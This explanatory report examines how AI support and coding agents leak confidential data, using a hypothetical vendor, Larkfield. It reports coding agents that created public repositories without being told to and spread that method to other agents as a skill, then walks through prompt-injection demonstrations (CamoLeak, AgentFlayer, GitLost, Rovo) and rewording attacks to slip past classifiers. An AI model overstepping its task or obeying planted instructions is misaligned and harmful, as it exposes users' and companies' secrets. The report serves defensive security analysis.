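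Both teams chose scenarios in which agents are likely to overshare, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The rates therefore overstate the danger in ordinary use, and Opus 5's higher rate doesn't mean that it leaks more readily than Opus 4.7. No test covers both these models and those in CRMArena-Pro, so the improvement since 2025 can't be quantified. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI clearly leak less than their competitors, but newer models don't always leak less than older ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released months earlier, although the two belong to different product lines.

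Leak rates also depend on the kind of secret. On average, the agents in AgentCIScope leaked 17 percent of the credit-card details they were supposed to protect and 85 percent of the personal preferences. They were much better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any context than facts whose sensitivity depends on the situation. A remark that long sheet names crash the converter looks like any other bug report, so agents would probably treat it more like a preference than a credit-card number.

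A support agent also answers the same question many times. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks on which Opus 5 leaked at least once rose from 32.5 to 46 percent. If every run had the same independent chance of a leak, the share would have reached about 86 percent (1 − 0.675⁵). The agent must therefore leak repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others, so a company could find many of the dangerous questions in testing, before customers ask them.

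Better instructions can reduce leaks without making the agent less useful. Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient and what would be appropriate for that person before writing a reply. Among the requests the models attempted, the average leak rate fell from 52 to 16 percent, while the share of replies with all the required information rose from 63 to 86 percent. Fu and colleagues had less success with a similar instruction on GPT-5. The share of cases with a leak fell from 28 to 22 percent, and the agent conveyed less of the essential information. Training may also help. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained in selective disclosure leaked less and did not misrepresent things more often.

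None of these methods brought leaks close to zero across a broad set of tasks. Fu told LeadDev, a website for software engineering managers, that "we cannot just trust the model itself".

### The screenshot leak of September 2026

In September 2026, the security company Glow announced that coding agents had made more than 13,000 internal images public. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were in more than 900 GitHub repositories (project folders), according to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026). The images included customer billing records and pictures of unreleased features.

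In each case that Glow examined, a developer made an ordinary request for an agent to change something on a screen and show reviewers the result. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) explains that GitHub's command-line tool, which the agents used, couldn't attach images to a code review until 1 September. Images stored in the private repository appeared broken to reviewers. So the agents put the images in new public repositories, which they usually created under the developer's personal account.

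Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory. It asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, to change the colour of a heading in a test version of the game Minesweeper and show the result. The agent reasoned that it had to host the screenshots elsewhere and created a public repository for them. Nobody had told it to publish anything, but it did so to finish the job, just as an agent might reveal the trigger to help Larkfield's customer.

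At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published images of a utility company's billing records while checking a repair to an internal billing screen. The agent ran on an employee's laptop and used a repository outside the manufacturer's GitHub organisation, so the security team didn't notice. The images were still public when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

Glow sells software to prevent such leaks and hasn't published how it found or counted the images. It also hasn't said whether any outsider other than its own researchers downloaded them. The agents were working for developers rather than answering customers, so the case is evidence about how agents behave in general and doesn't show how often support agents leak.

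The leak also spread from one agent to another. The Hacker News reported that agents working for several engineers at one software company began posting screenshots publicly in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill" (a file of instructions that an agent loads and follows) to use on every ticket. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features weeks or months from release. If Larkfield's agent saved its successful answers the same way, it could repeat one revealing workaround to every customer who reported the crash.

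## How can an outsider make the agent reveal a secret ticket?

Larkfield's customer learned about an unpatched vulnerability while trying to open a workbook. An attacker who wants such details can ask the same agent in the chat, or plant instructions in a ticket, file or comment that an AI system will read later.

### Asking in the chat

The least noticeable attack is to pose as an honest customer. An attacker invents a crash, reports it politely and reads the agent's explanation for details from a secret ticket. Because the message doesn't tell the agent to break any rule, a filter that looks for attacks has nothing to detect. The attacker has to guess where a flaw might be, but can test each guess with a single message.

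An attacker can also try to persuade the agent to do something it shouldn't, for example by claiming to be an employee. This can take very little skill. In December 2025 the security company Tenable showed that a travel-booking agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, changed a recorded price from $1,000 a night to zero when a user typed a request for it.

In a direct request like this, the attacker types the request and receives the reply. Planted instructions take effect when someone else's AI tool reads them, and that tool often has its user's access to private data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", uses it only for planted text and calls direct trickery "jailbreaking". He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they think the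 worst outcome is an embarrassing reply. Tenable and others use "prompt injection" for both, so a published success rate may refer to either kind of attack.

A user who tricks an ordinary chatbot can get only information they could already access. But Larkfield's agent searches with a service account that can read every ticket, so a stranger typing in the chat has as much to gain as one who plants instructions for an engineer's AI tool.

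### The three conditions of a leak

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Larkfield's agent has all three. Its service account can read the secret tickets, and the agent reads messages from strangers and replies to them.

Untrusted text is dangerous because a model may treat it as an instruction. Web developers faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. They solved it by keeping what users type separate from the commands. A reader commenting in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* explains that the same fix doesn't work for agents, because a user's words to an agent are supposed to be instructions. Larkfield's agent has to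 act on its customers' requests to be useful to them.

An agent can leak stolen data in ways much less obvious than stating it in a reply. Willison points out that it can request a web page, load an image or give the user a link to click, because the address can contain the data. Vendors have fixed most of the cases he collected, usually by blocking the method the attacker used to get the data out.

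Removing any one of the three conditions would stop the theft, but a support agent has to read strangers' messages and reply to them. That leaves access to private data as the only condition Larkfield can remove without switching the agent off.

### A zero-day description taken from a private ticket

In June 2025, a researcher at the security company Legit Security found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers developers' questions about their code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a demonstration attack that targeted the same kind of record Larkfield wants to protect.

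The researcher put instructions in the description of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. They were in a hidden comment, which GitHub doesn't display to human readers. When a developer asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot also read the comment and followed the instructions. Copilot had that developer's permissions, which covered private repositories the researcher couldn't open.

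Getting the data out was harder because GitHub's pages don't load images from other websites, partly to prevent image requests from leaking data. The researcher found a way to send the text through GitHub's own image service, and used it to extract the description of a zero-day vulnerability from an issue (GitHub's word for a ticket) in a private project. The same method also extracted access keys stored in the victim's code.

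By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. News of the flaw came out in October. *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists coverage from 8 October.

The fix blocked the researcher's method of getting the data out, which was the part of the attack that had taken the most ingenuity. An attacker wouldn't need such a method against a support agent, because the agent already sends its answers to the attacker. Turning off images in Larkfield's chat window would therefore do little to protect its tickets.

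### Agents that answer strangers

Two other demonstrations involved agents that reply to outsiders without a person checking first.

In the first, researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, attacked a customer-service agent. The consultancy McKinsey had built the original with Copilot Studio, and Microsoft used it as a showcase. Zenity's researchers made a simplified copy and connected it to Salesforce, whose software stores customer records. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the attack needed nothing but email:

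1. The agent monitored an inbox and acted on any message that arrived, whoever had sent it. This was the entry point.
2. The researchers first persuaded the agent to name its data sources and tools.
3. They then emailed instructions that used those names. The agent looked up the data through its own connections, which had access to all the customer records.
4. The agent emailed the results to the attacker. One reply contained an entire file of support accounts, and another contained dozens of customer records.

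Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix is mainly a classifier, a program that recognises attacks and stops them from reaching the agent. The classifier blocks the messages Zenity used, but Zenity expects other wordings to get through.

Zenity showed the attack at the DEF CON security conference in August 2025. Mitchell's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (2025) explains that the Salesforce account was a test account, so no real customer's data leaked. It also reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remain open to similar attacks. Some caution about such claims is sensible. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the findings sobering but is instinctively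 suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. In this case, Microsoft confirmed the behaviour before fixing it.

The second demonstration, GitLost, used a public issue. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature introduced in 2026, lets an AI agent do routine work on a project, such as responding to new issues. The security company Noma tested a workflow that read an issue after a person or program assigned it, then replied in a public comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

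Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive and contained instructions for the agent. They needed no account with the target organisation. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent fetched the README (the file that introduces a project) from one private and one public repository and posted both publicly.

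The agent could have read much more than a README. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that by default an agent can read only its own repository and public ones. A company has to add an access token to let it into other private repositories. The agent can then search the issues and code in every repository that the token opens, unless the company also sets a limit. Larkfield gave its agent similarly broad access through a service account that covered all 20,000 tickets.

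GitHub had protections that should have stopped the attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, Noma's researchers tried variations until a small change of wording got past these protections. Noma didn't think a code change could solve the problem, so it then proposed adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing access tokens between repositories. GitHub had not added the warning when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* appeared in July 2026.

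GitHub already offered one relevant control. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that hides content from the agent depending on who wrote it and whether a trusted person has vetted it. A strict setting could hide a stranger's issue, which suits a project whose agent mostly works for its own developers. It would not suit a support agent, because it would also hide the customers' messages that the agent is supposed to answer.

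Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, argues that a private repository was secure only while all its readers were human employees. Once an agent can read it, he says, companies should treat its contents as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

### Instructions that wait for an employee

A company that keeps its customer-facing agent out of the tracker can still be vulnerable if its employees use AI tools on text that customers have written. In a June 2025 demonstration by Cato Networks, a support engineer's AI tool followed instructions in an outsider's ticket.

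In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) carried out an attack through Jira Service Management, the Atlassian software that companies use to receive support requests. A tool used an engineer's permissions to reach internal data through Atlassian's MCP server, which the attacker could not access, and the data came out through the support ticket.

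Waizel and colleagues add that a bot or an automated integration could take the place of the person in the middle. No employee would then have to open the ticket, and the attack would closely resemble one on Larkfield's agent.

Willison (2025) could not tell whether Atlassian had made any fix, and doubted that a tool combining all three conditions could be fixed. He recommended that a person approve any reply an attacker might see. That would work for an engineer who handles a few dozen tickets a day, but not for an agent meant to answer customers by itself.

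Atlassian's own assistant, Rovo, had a similar weakness in 2026. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an employee who asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets and uploads a guide found online. Hidden instructions in the guide make Rovo search Jira and Confluence (Atlassian's software for internal documents), then open a web address on the attacker's site that contains the stolen text. The attacker reads the tickets in the site's logs.

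Rovo never asked for approval, and an employee who reopened the chat later saw only sensible suggestions for the tickets. Turning off web search for the whole organisation didn't help, because Rovo could still use its tool for opening web addresses. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, also found that Rovo displayed images from web addresses in its answers, which gave attackers another way to extract data.

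PromptArmor says that support tickets would work in place of the uploaded guide, so an outsider could reach Rovo without persuading an employee to download anything.

PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on 23 May 2026. Atlassian replied two days later with thanks and a case number, but did not answer follow-up messages in June and July. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August.

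### How near do these attacks come to Larkfield's case?

In none of the five demonstrations does a support agent tell a customer about an unpatched flaw. Each includes some parts of that event.

| Demonstration | What reached the outsider | Main difference from an attack on Larkfield's agent |
|---|---|---|
| CamoLeak | The description of a zero-day vulnerability | The assistant was answering a developer |
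| Cato's Jira attack | Internal data from the support system | An employee had to run the AI tool |
| Copilot Studio | Customer records | The agent had no connection to an issue tracker |
| GitLost | The README of a private repository | The agent handled a project's issues, and the file contained no vulnerability details |
| Rovo | Jira tickets and internal documents | An employee had to give the assistant a task |

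Of these attacks, CamoLeak stole the data most like a secret ticket. The Copilot Studio attack used the most similar method, in which a stranger wrote to a customer-service agent and it replied with private data. That attack lacked access to an issue tracker, which Larkfield would provide by connecting such an agent to its own.

Security companies staged all five attacks, and they profit when customers worry about AI agents. Their work shows that the attacks were possible but gives little evidence of how often criminals try them. The evidence is strongest for CamoLeak and Copilot Studio, where the vendors fixed the problem.

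### How often do attacks succeed against current models?

AI companies now test models for prompt injection before release and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. The table shows those VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 4.8, released in May. "Safeguards" are extra protections around the model. All rates for screen and browser tasks were measured with the model's extended reasoning turned on.

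| Model | What the agent was doing | Safeguards | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Writing code in a restricted setting | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using programs through their windows and buttons | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using programs through their windows and buttons | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using programs through their windows and buttons | On | 200 | 57.1% |
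| Opus 4.8 | Browsing the web | Off | 1 | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browsing the web | On | 1 | 0.5% |

Every attack on Opus 4.6 failed in one setting, but most succeeded in another, so a vendor can't assume that a model's best score applies to a support agent. For Opus 4.8, the safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt by a factor of about 60. With the safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

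Newer models generally do better in these tests. Without safeguards, the browser attacks succeeded in 50.7 percent of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model, and 5.9 percent against Mythos Preview, a stronger model that was not on general sale. Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5 reports the best result yet on a prompt-injection test from the security company Gray Swan, but describes the model's overall resistance to attacks as similar to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

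OpenAI's published results are less detailed. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the company gave a single score for resistance to attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside data. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for the previous model, as VentureBeat noted. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. OpenAI tested attacks it already knew about, whereas Anthropic used an attacker that adapts its approach as it goes.

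An outsider can attack a support agent connected to a tracker through the chat or through the tickets it retrieves, and tickets seem to be the more dangerous route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked when sent directly through chat, but succeeded more often through tools and outside content.

The most encouraging result comes from a public challenge rather than a company's own test. An email assistant running on Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret (Willison, 2026). Willison sees this as a sign that AI companies' training against prompt injection is working.

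The assistant's task was easier than Larkfield's in one way, because its instructions named the file that held the secret and said never to reveal the contents in response to anything in an email. Larkfield can't point to a single file, because its secrets are scattered over 200 tickets. The challenge also tested only whether the assistant resisted attacks, not whether it would mention a sensitive fact in a helpful answer, which is the weakness that an invented crash report exploits.

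### Why a low success rate does not protect a public chat window

An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose Larkfield's agent resisted attacks as well as Opus 4.8 with safeguards, so that one attempt in 200 succeeded. An attacker who sent 20 messages a day for the five weeks before the fix would make 700 attempts. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97 percent. With 100 attempts, it would be about 39 percent.

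The formula overestimates how quickly repeated attacks succeed because real attempts aren't independent. At 17.8 percent per attempt, independent attacks on Opus 4.6 would have reached a 79 percent success rate after eight attempts, but in Anthropic's test this took 200. Some situations must be much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed many times against one agent is probably facing a hard one. Still, allowing 200 attempts instead of one more than quadrupled the success rate in that test.

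The 6,000 failures in a row in the email challenge don't rule out a success rate as high as one in 2,000 attempts. At that rate, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing that many failures in a row (0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰), and the attacker with 700 attempts would succeed at least once about 30 percent of the time.

A chat window makes repeated attempts easy. The attacker sees each reply within seconds and can adjust the next message, as Noma's researchers did with GitHub's protections. Planted instructions usually give slower feedback, because the attacker has to wait for someone's AI tool to read them.

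Larkfield can make this harder by verifying customers' identities, limiting how many messages each may send, and having staff look into accounts that keep asking about security. Against a single impatient attacker, these measures could help more than a small improvement in the model. They work less well against someone who uses several accounts, and they can't stop an attacker from practising elsewhere. Zenity's researchers built their own copy of the agent and developed their attack on it. An attacker who did the same could make the 700 attempts in private and send only the successful one to Larkfield's agent.

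The attacker also needs to succeed only once. A shop can reverse a refund that its agent granted by mistake, but Larkfield can't undo the disclosure once an attacker learns how to trigger a flaw. Despite the 6,000 failures, Willison advises against using an agent wherever a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage. He writes that stopping 95 percent of attacks, as some security products claim to do, is "very much a failing grade" in web security, because an attacker can keep looking for the other five percent.

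## How does the system know which tickets are secret?

Larkfield can keep its agent away from 200 secret tickets only if something in the data distinguishes them from the other 19,800. Usually this is an access label, which somebody has to apply and remove at the right times. If nobody applies it, the search treats the ticket as an ordinary bug. If somebody removes it too early, anyone may read about a flaw that can still be exploited.

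### Chromium's scheme

Chromium publishes the rules that its staff and software follow. Chromium's *Security Fields, Hotlists, and Issue Access / Visibility* describes an audience that grows in three steps:

1. **A new report** starts out restricted to the project's security group. For flaws of medium severity or above, Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* adds only the engineers directly involved in the repair.
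2. **When a developer marks the ticket fixed**, a program called Blintz opens it to a larger group. This includes outside companies that build products on Chromium and need to copy the fix into them. Sellers of antivirus software don't qualify for membership on the strength of that business.
3. **When the ticket has been closed for more than 14 weeks**, Blintz makes it public.

Low-severity flaws get less protection. All project contributors may be able to see them after triage, and if nobody is working on one, it may become public after four weeks without a fix.

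Staff can stop the automatic opening by putting a ticket on a list called SecurityEmbargo. They do this when another organisation controls the disclosure date, for example because the flaw is in code that Chromium borrowed from another project. They also do it when the ticket's history would reveal the identity of a reporter who wants to stay anonymous. Blintz then leaves the ticket alone until someone takes it off the list.

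Without automatic opening, old tickets would stay restricted until somebody remembered them, and a support agent that followed the labels would withhold harmless information for years. Chromium chose 14 weeks because by then important fixes should have reached users, and users should have had time to install them. But the published rule depends only on how long a ticket has been closed, and closed tickets include duplicates, invalid reports and bugs that the project has decided not to fix, as well as repaired ones.

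Duplicates are the most worrying of these. Suppose a second researcher reports Larkfield's sheet-name flaw and attaches another demonstration file. An engineer closes the new ticket as a duplicate the next day and keeps working from the original. If the fix takes 16 weeks to reach customers, a rule like Chromium's would publish the second file almost two weeks before customers could protect themselves, even though the original would still be secret. Tickets closed as "won't fix" are often harmless, but some may describe a real weakness that the company has decided not to patch.

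### The exposure of May 2026

On 20 May 2026, Chromium's issue tracker made public a report containing working exploit code for a flaw Google had not fully fixed. The researcher Lyra Rebane had reported the flaw in December 2022. It was in Background Fetch, which lets a long download continue after the user leaves a web page. A malicious page could use the flaw to keep its code running in the browser, even after a restart. CSO Online's *Google leaks details for Chromium bug that can turn browsers into bots* (2026) explained that an attacker could then use thousands of visitors' browsers to flood a website with traffic. The code stayed inside the browser and couldn't read the user's files.

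ThreatCluster's *Google Exposes Unfixed Chromium Flaw Allowing Remote Code Execution* (2026), which credits its dates to the news site BleepingComputer, reports that someone marked the ticket fixed on 10 February 2026, but it was soon open again. According to HackingPassion's *Google Leaked the Chrome Bug That Turns Your Browser Into a Botnet*, staff changed its labels so the report could go through Google's reward programme, then marked it fixed again on 12 February. Rebane received $1,000. Google had fixed part of the problem in January 2023 by changing how browsers displayed these downloads, but the deeper change needed to stop the code from running indefinitely had not reached users.

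HackingPassion, a personal blog that sells a hacking course, attributes the exposure to the 14-week rule. It cites no statement from Google about the cause, but the dates fit. Fourteen weeks is 98 days, and 20 May was 97 days after the 12 February closure and 99 days after the 10 February one. Chromium's documentation also describes a program that makes tickets public at this point, so the rule very probably caused the exposure, although the dates don't show which closure started the 14 weeks.

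News articles differ on how long the flaw went unfixed. Android Authority's *Your browser could already be part of a botnet* (2026) gives 29 months, Cyber Security News' *Google Publishes Exploit Code for Unfixed Chromium Bug* gives more than 42, and HotHardware's *Millions of Chrome and Edge Users Exposed To Alarming Exploit* gives 46. December 2022 to May 2026 is about 41 months. Android Authority's figure can't be right, because the same article dates the bug report to late 2022.

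Reports of the flaw also disagree about its severity. Android Authority calls it an S1, the second-highest rating, while Cyber Security News and HackingPassion give it Priority 1 and Severity 2 (S2). In Chromium's scheme, S1 means high severity and S2 means medium, and both normally receive Priority 1. Most likely, someone confused the priority with the severity, and Google had rated the flaw medium.

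Google restricted the ticket again after Rebane pointed out that the flaw could still be exploited. By then readers had archived the ticket, and CSO Online reported that copies were easy to find. HackingPassion says that the fix arrived in Chrome 149. Google's *Chrome 149* (2026) dates that version to 2 June, 13 days after the exposure, but doesn't mention a fix for Background Fetch.

The access label was wrong for a short time, so a support agent that obeyed every label would not have protected the ticket in this case. The damage could also have continued after the label was corrected, because some support systems answer from copies of tickets. A copy made on 20 May would have stayed in such a system until someone refreshed or deleted it.

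### When should a ticket stop being secret?

A company can remove a ticket's secrecy label when an engineer marks the flaw fixed, when the company releases the fix, or when customers have installed it. These events can be months apart.

The "fixed" status is the easiest to use because it is already a field in the tracker, but it is the weakest evidence that users are safe. Chromium tells developers to set it as soon as a complete fix is in the main code, before anyone has copied the fix into the versions people run. At best, the status means that a fix exists, and in May 2026 it was set when one didn't.

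A company can check whether a fix has been released by confirming that the changed code is in a version customers can download, then running the demonstration from the ticket against that version. On the day Rebane's report became public, the exploit still worked on a test version of Chrome and on Microsoft's Edge. If the tracker had required a failed exploit attempt before making the ticket public, the report would have stayed private.

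Waiting until users have updated protects the most people. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* for Chrome 152 (August 2026) says Google may restrict bug details until a majority of users have the fix, and for longer if the flaw is in a shared library that other projects haven't yet fixed. Chromium describes the same goal, but its 14-week timer starts the day the fix enters the code. The timer is therefore an estimate of when most users will be safe, and the published rule includes no check of that estimate.

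The estimate suits a browser that normally updates itself better than it suits Larkfield, whose customers install new versions on their own servers. If its engineers finished the sheet-name fix today and released it in five weeks, a 14-week timer would open the ticket nine weeks after the release. If testing then delayed the release by ten weeks, the ticket would open a week before the fix came out.

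Counting the nine weeks from the release would solve that problem, but nine weeks may still be too short. Moody's figure of three months for patching exploited vulnerabilities suggests that many customers would still be running the old version by then. "A majority" is also a low standard. If Larkfield had 1,000 customers and opened the ticket when 510 had updated, the other 490 would be exposed to anyone who read it.

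Larkfield can release the information in a ticket in stages. It can disclose that version 6.5 repairs a security flaw when the version is released, and keep the demonstration file restricted until most customers have updated. A single label on the whole ticket can't mark one part public and another restricted, so Larkfield needs to label the parts separately or write a separate text for customers.

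### Secrets that carry no label

All of this assumes that somebody recognised the flaw and labelled it. The Chromium project asks anyone who notices a wrong label to correct it, because so much depends on the labels. That request suggests that mistakes are common.

Some potentially dangerous bugs are filed as ordinary tickets by policy. If a flaw doesn't affect Chrome as Google ships it, Chromium may file it as a normal, public bug. The same flaw can be exploitable in another company's product that uses the code with different settings, and Chromium warns that attackers can search public tickets and code changes for such cases. Larkfield would face a similar problem with a flaw in a feature that is off by default but that some customers have turned on.

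Other tickets look ordinary because nobody has yet realized that they describe a vulnerability. Chromium reasonably treats a bug that only crashes or freezes the program as a stability problem, but a crash can turn out to be a symptom of a more serious flaw. Several customers may have complained to Larkfield about crashes with long sheet names before the outside researcher showed that an attacker could use those names to run code. Their tickets would have no label, and they would stay unrestricted when an engineer restricts the researcher's report, along with any comments in which engineers worked out the cause of the crash.

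A support agent can itself create unlabelled tickets that reveal vulnerabilities if, like Maven AGI's, it opens a new ticket whenever it finds no match. If Larkfield hid all its secret tickets from such an agent, the agent would find no known bug for the customer's crash and would file an unlabelled ticket describing how to cause it. An engineer might then explain the crash in a reply, and the next customer's search could retrieve both the ticket and the reply.

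Employees also have to discuss a flaw in order to fix it, and they do so in places that the tracker's label doesn't cover. These are invented examples from Larkfield:

| Where the copy is | What an employee might write | What controls who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chat | "The sheet-name crash is exploitable. Who can review the patch?" | Membership of the channel |
| Internal wiki | "6.5: security fix in the converter, don't postpone" | The settings of the wiki page |
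| Commit message (the note an engineer attaches to a code change) | "Check length of sheet name before copying" | Access to the code |
| Linked ticket | "Can't release until the sheet-name overrun is fixed" | That ticket's own label |
| Support case | "Engineering says to keep names under 1,000 characters" | The help-desk software |

The support case may be the most dangerous for Larkfield, because a company has good reason to let its agent learn from past answers to customers. An employee who gave one trusted customer a workaround over the phone probably didn't expect an agent to offer it to everyone.

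Background Fetch is an example of a hint appearing outside the tracker. In November 2025, six months before the exposure, a Google engineer publicly proposed removing the feature. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) gave low use and the effort of dealing with "ongoing security issues" as reasons. The engineer withdrew the proposal within a week, after others at Google and in the Chromium project worried that some websites depended on the feature. The message didn't mention Rebane's report and may have referred to something else, such as the Background Fetch flaw described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1504*, which affected versions of Chrome before 144.0.7559.110. Still, any reader could learn that Background Fetch had unresolved security problems, and no label on Rebane's ticket could have prevented that.

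Larkfield can look for copies of secret information with the same kind of search that exposes it. It can use the text of each secret ticket as a query, retrieve the most similar tickets, wiki pages and support cases, and ask an engineer to check them. It should repeat the search as people add to the ticket, because a search based on the older text can miss copies of newer comments.

### Software that looks for security bugs

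Searching for copies works only when the company already knows about a flaw. To find security bugs that nobody has recognised, it needs a program, called a classifier, that sorts tickets into "security" and "ordinary".

Reproducing a bug gives the most reliable evidence of whether it is a vulnerability. In Chromium's worked example, a member of the security team gives a reporter's demonstration of a bug to ClusterFuzz, an automated testing system. ClusterFuzz confirms that the program writes past the end of its memory, that the bug is new, and that it affects all current versions. Larkfield could run the same kind of test on every workbook that a customer attaches to a crash report. Many tickets contain no such file, so a classifier must rely on the text alone. Engineers can train a classifier on tickets they have already labelled, or give a language model written instructions for judging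 each ticket.

The classifier's recall is the share of security tickets it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary tickets it flags by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that Larkfield's classifier had 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate. The company would have to measure the real rates on a sample of its own tickets.

| | Flagged and withheld | Left for the agent to search |
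|---|---|---|
| 200 secret tickets | 180 | 20 |
| 19,800 ordinary tickets | 990 | 18,810 |

Only about 15 percent of the 1,170 tickets that the agent could no longer use would be secret. False alarms usually outnumber real finds when a classifier looks for something rare. If an engineer needed two minutes to check each flagged ticket, checking them all would take 39 hours, which is manageable once but tiresome if the classifier runs on the whole tracker every week.

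The 20 missed tickets are the more serious problem. They would make up about 0.1 percent of the remaining tickets, so five tickets picked at random would include one of them only about 0.5 percent of the time, down from 5 percent. But customers' questions don't select tickets at random. A classifier that reads text is most likely to miss security tickets that read like ordinary crash reports, and those tickets are also the most likely to match a customer's question.

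Larkfield should be wary of a seller who quotes overall accuracy. This classifier would be right about 95 percent of the time, but a program that labeled every ticket ordinary would be right 99 percent of the time without finding any of the secret ones.

The company could set the classifier to flag more tickets. If that raised recall to 99 percent and false positives to 20 percent, the classifier would miss only two secret tickets, but the agent would lose access to 3,960 ordinary ones. Combining the classifier with existing labels is a better tradeoff. If engineers had already labelled 180 of the 200 secret tickets, the classifier would have to find only the other 20, and at 90 percent recall it would miss two. In practice it would probably miss more, because the engineers had already missed those 20 tickets, and a classifier trained on their labels would have learned to repeat their mistakes.

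### Blocking marked tickets or admitting approved ones

So far the agent has been free to read any ticket that nobody has marked secret. Larkfield could instead let it read only tickets that somebody has approved for customers. Either way, the search must filter tickets by these marks, and whether it does depends on whose permissions it uses.

An employee's oversight is easier to notice under approval than under blocking. Under blocking, if someone forgets to label a secret ticket, the agent can read it, and probably nobody will notice until an outsider has used the information. Under approval, if someone forgets to mark a ticket as safe, the agent can't help with a known bug. The company finds out when a customer complains or asks for a person, and it can approve the ticket the same day. Blocking also lets the agent read a new crash report before any engineer has considered whether the crash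 is dangerous, while approval keeps the report out of reach until someone has looked at it.

Reviewing 20,000 tickets at two minutes each would take one person about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. Since customers repeatedly ask about the same few bugs, Larkfield could begin with the 500 tickets that come up most often in support, which would take about 17 hours, and add others as customers ask about them. The agent would be less useful to someone with a rare problem, which is a real drawback because recognising obscure bugs is one of the reasons for connecting it to the tracker.

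Approval doesn't remove human error either. If secret tickets were as common among those 500 as in the whole tracker, there would be five of them. A reviewer with a 90 percent chance of recognising each one would still let at least one through about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Running the classifier on these tickets as well would reduce that to about 5 percent (1 − 0.99⁵) if it and the reviewer made their mistakes independently, which is optimistic. The classifier would also flag about 25 ordinary tickets by mistake, but the reviewer could recheck those in less than an hour, far less work than handling its false alarms across the whole tracker.

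Atlassian's support chat already works roughly this way, because it reads the company's public tracker and published documentation. A vendor without a public tracker can get much of the same protection by having an employee write two or three sentences about a bug for customers and letting the agent search only those. Approving the ticket itself is riskier because tickets change. A ticket that was harmless when approved in March may get a comment in April explaining how to exploit the bug, and the approval would cover that comment too. The customer text stays as the employee wrote it, though Larkfield would still need to withdraw it automatically whenever an engineer adds a security label to the bug's ticket.

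## Whose permissions should decide what the agent retrieves?

Larkfield's agent could search the tracker with the permissions of its service account, the employee who set it up, or the customer who is asking. The employee and customer figures in this table are invented.

| Whose permissions apply | Tickets the agent can read | Secret tickets among them |
|---|---|---|
| The service account's | 20,000 | 200 |
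| The support manager's, who set up the agent | 19,850 | 50 |
| The customer's | 503 | 0 |

The customer's 503 tickets are the 500 that Larkfield has approved for customers and three that she filed herself. The figure of zero is based on the assumption that the reviewers who approved the 500 made no mistakes.

The service account is the easiest choice, because one login works for every conversation and nobody has to record what each customer may read. But the agent can then fetch data that the people asking could not fetch themselves, a problem Arceo and Narsing call tool-mediated disclosure.

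An employee's permissions suit an AI assistant only when that employee alone uses it and receives its output. In both CamoLeak and Cato's Jira attack, the AI tool had an employee's permissions and an outsider got the results. A support agent with its manager's permissions would have the same mismatch in every conversation, because the customer receives the output.

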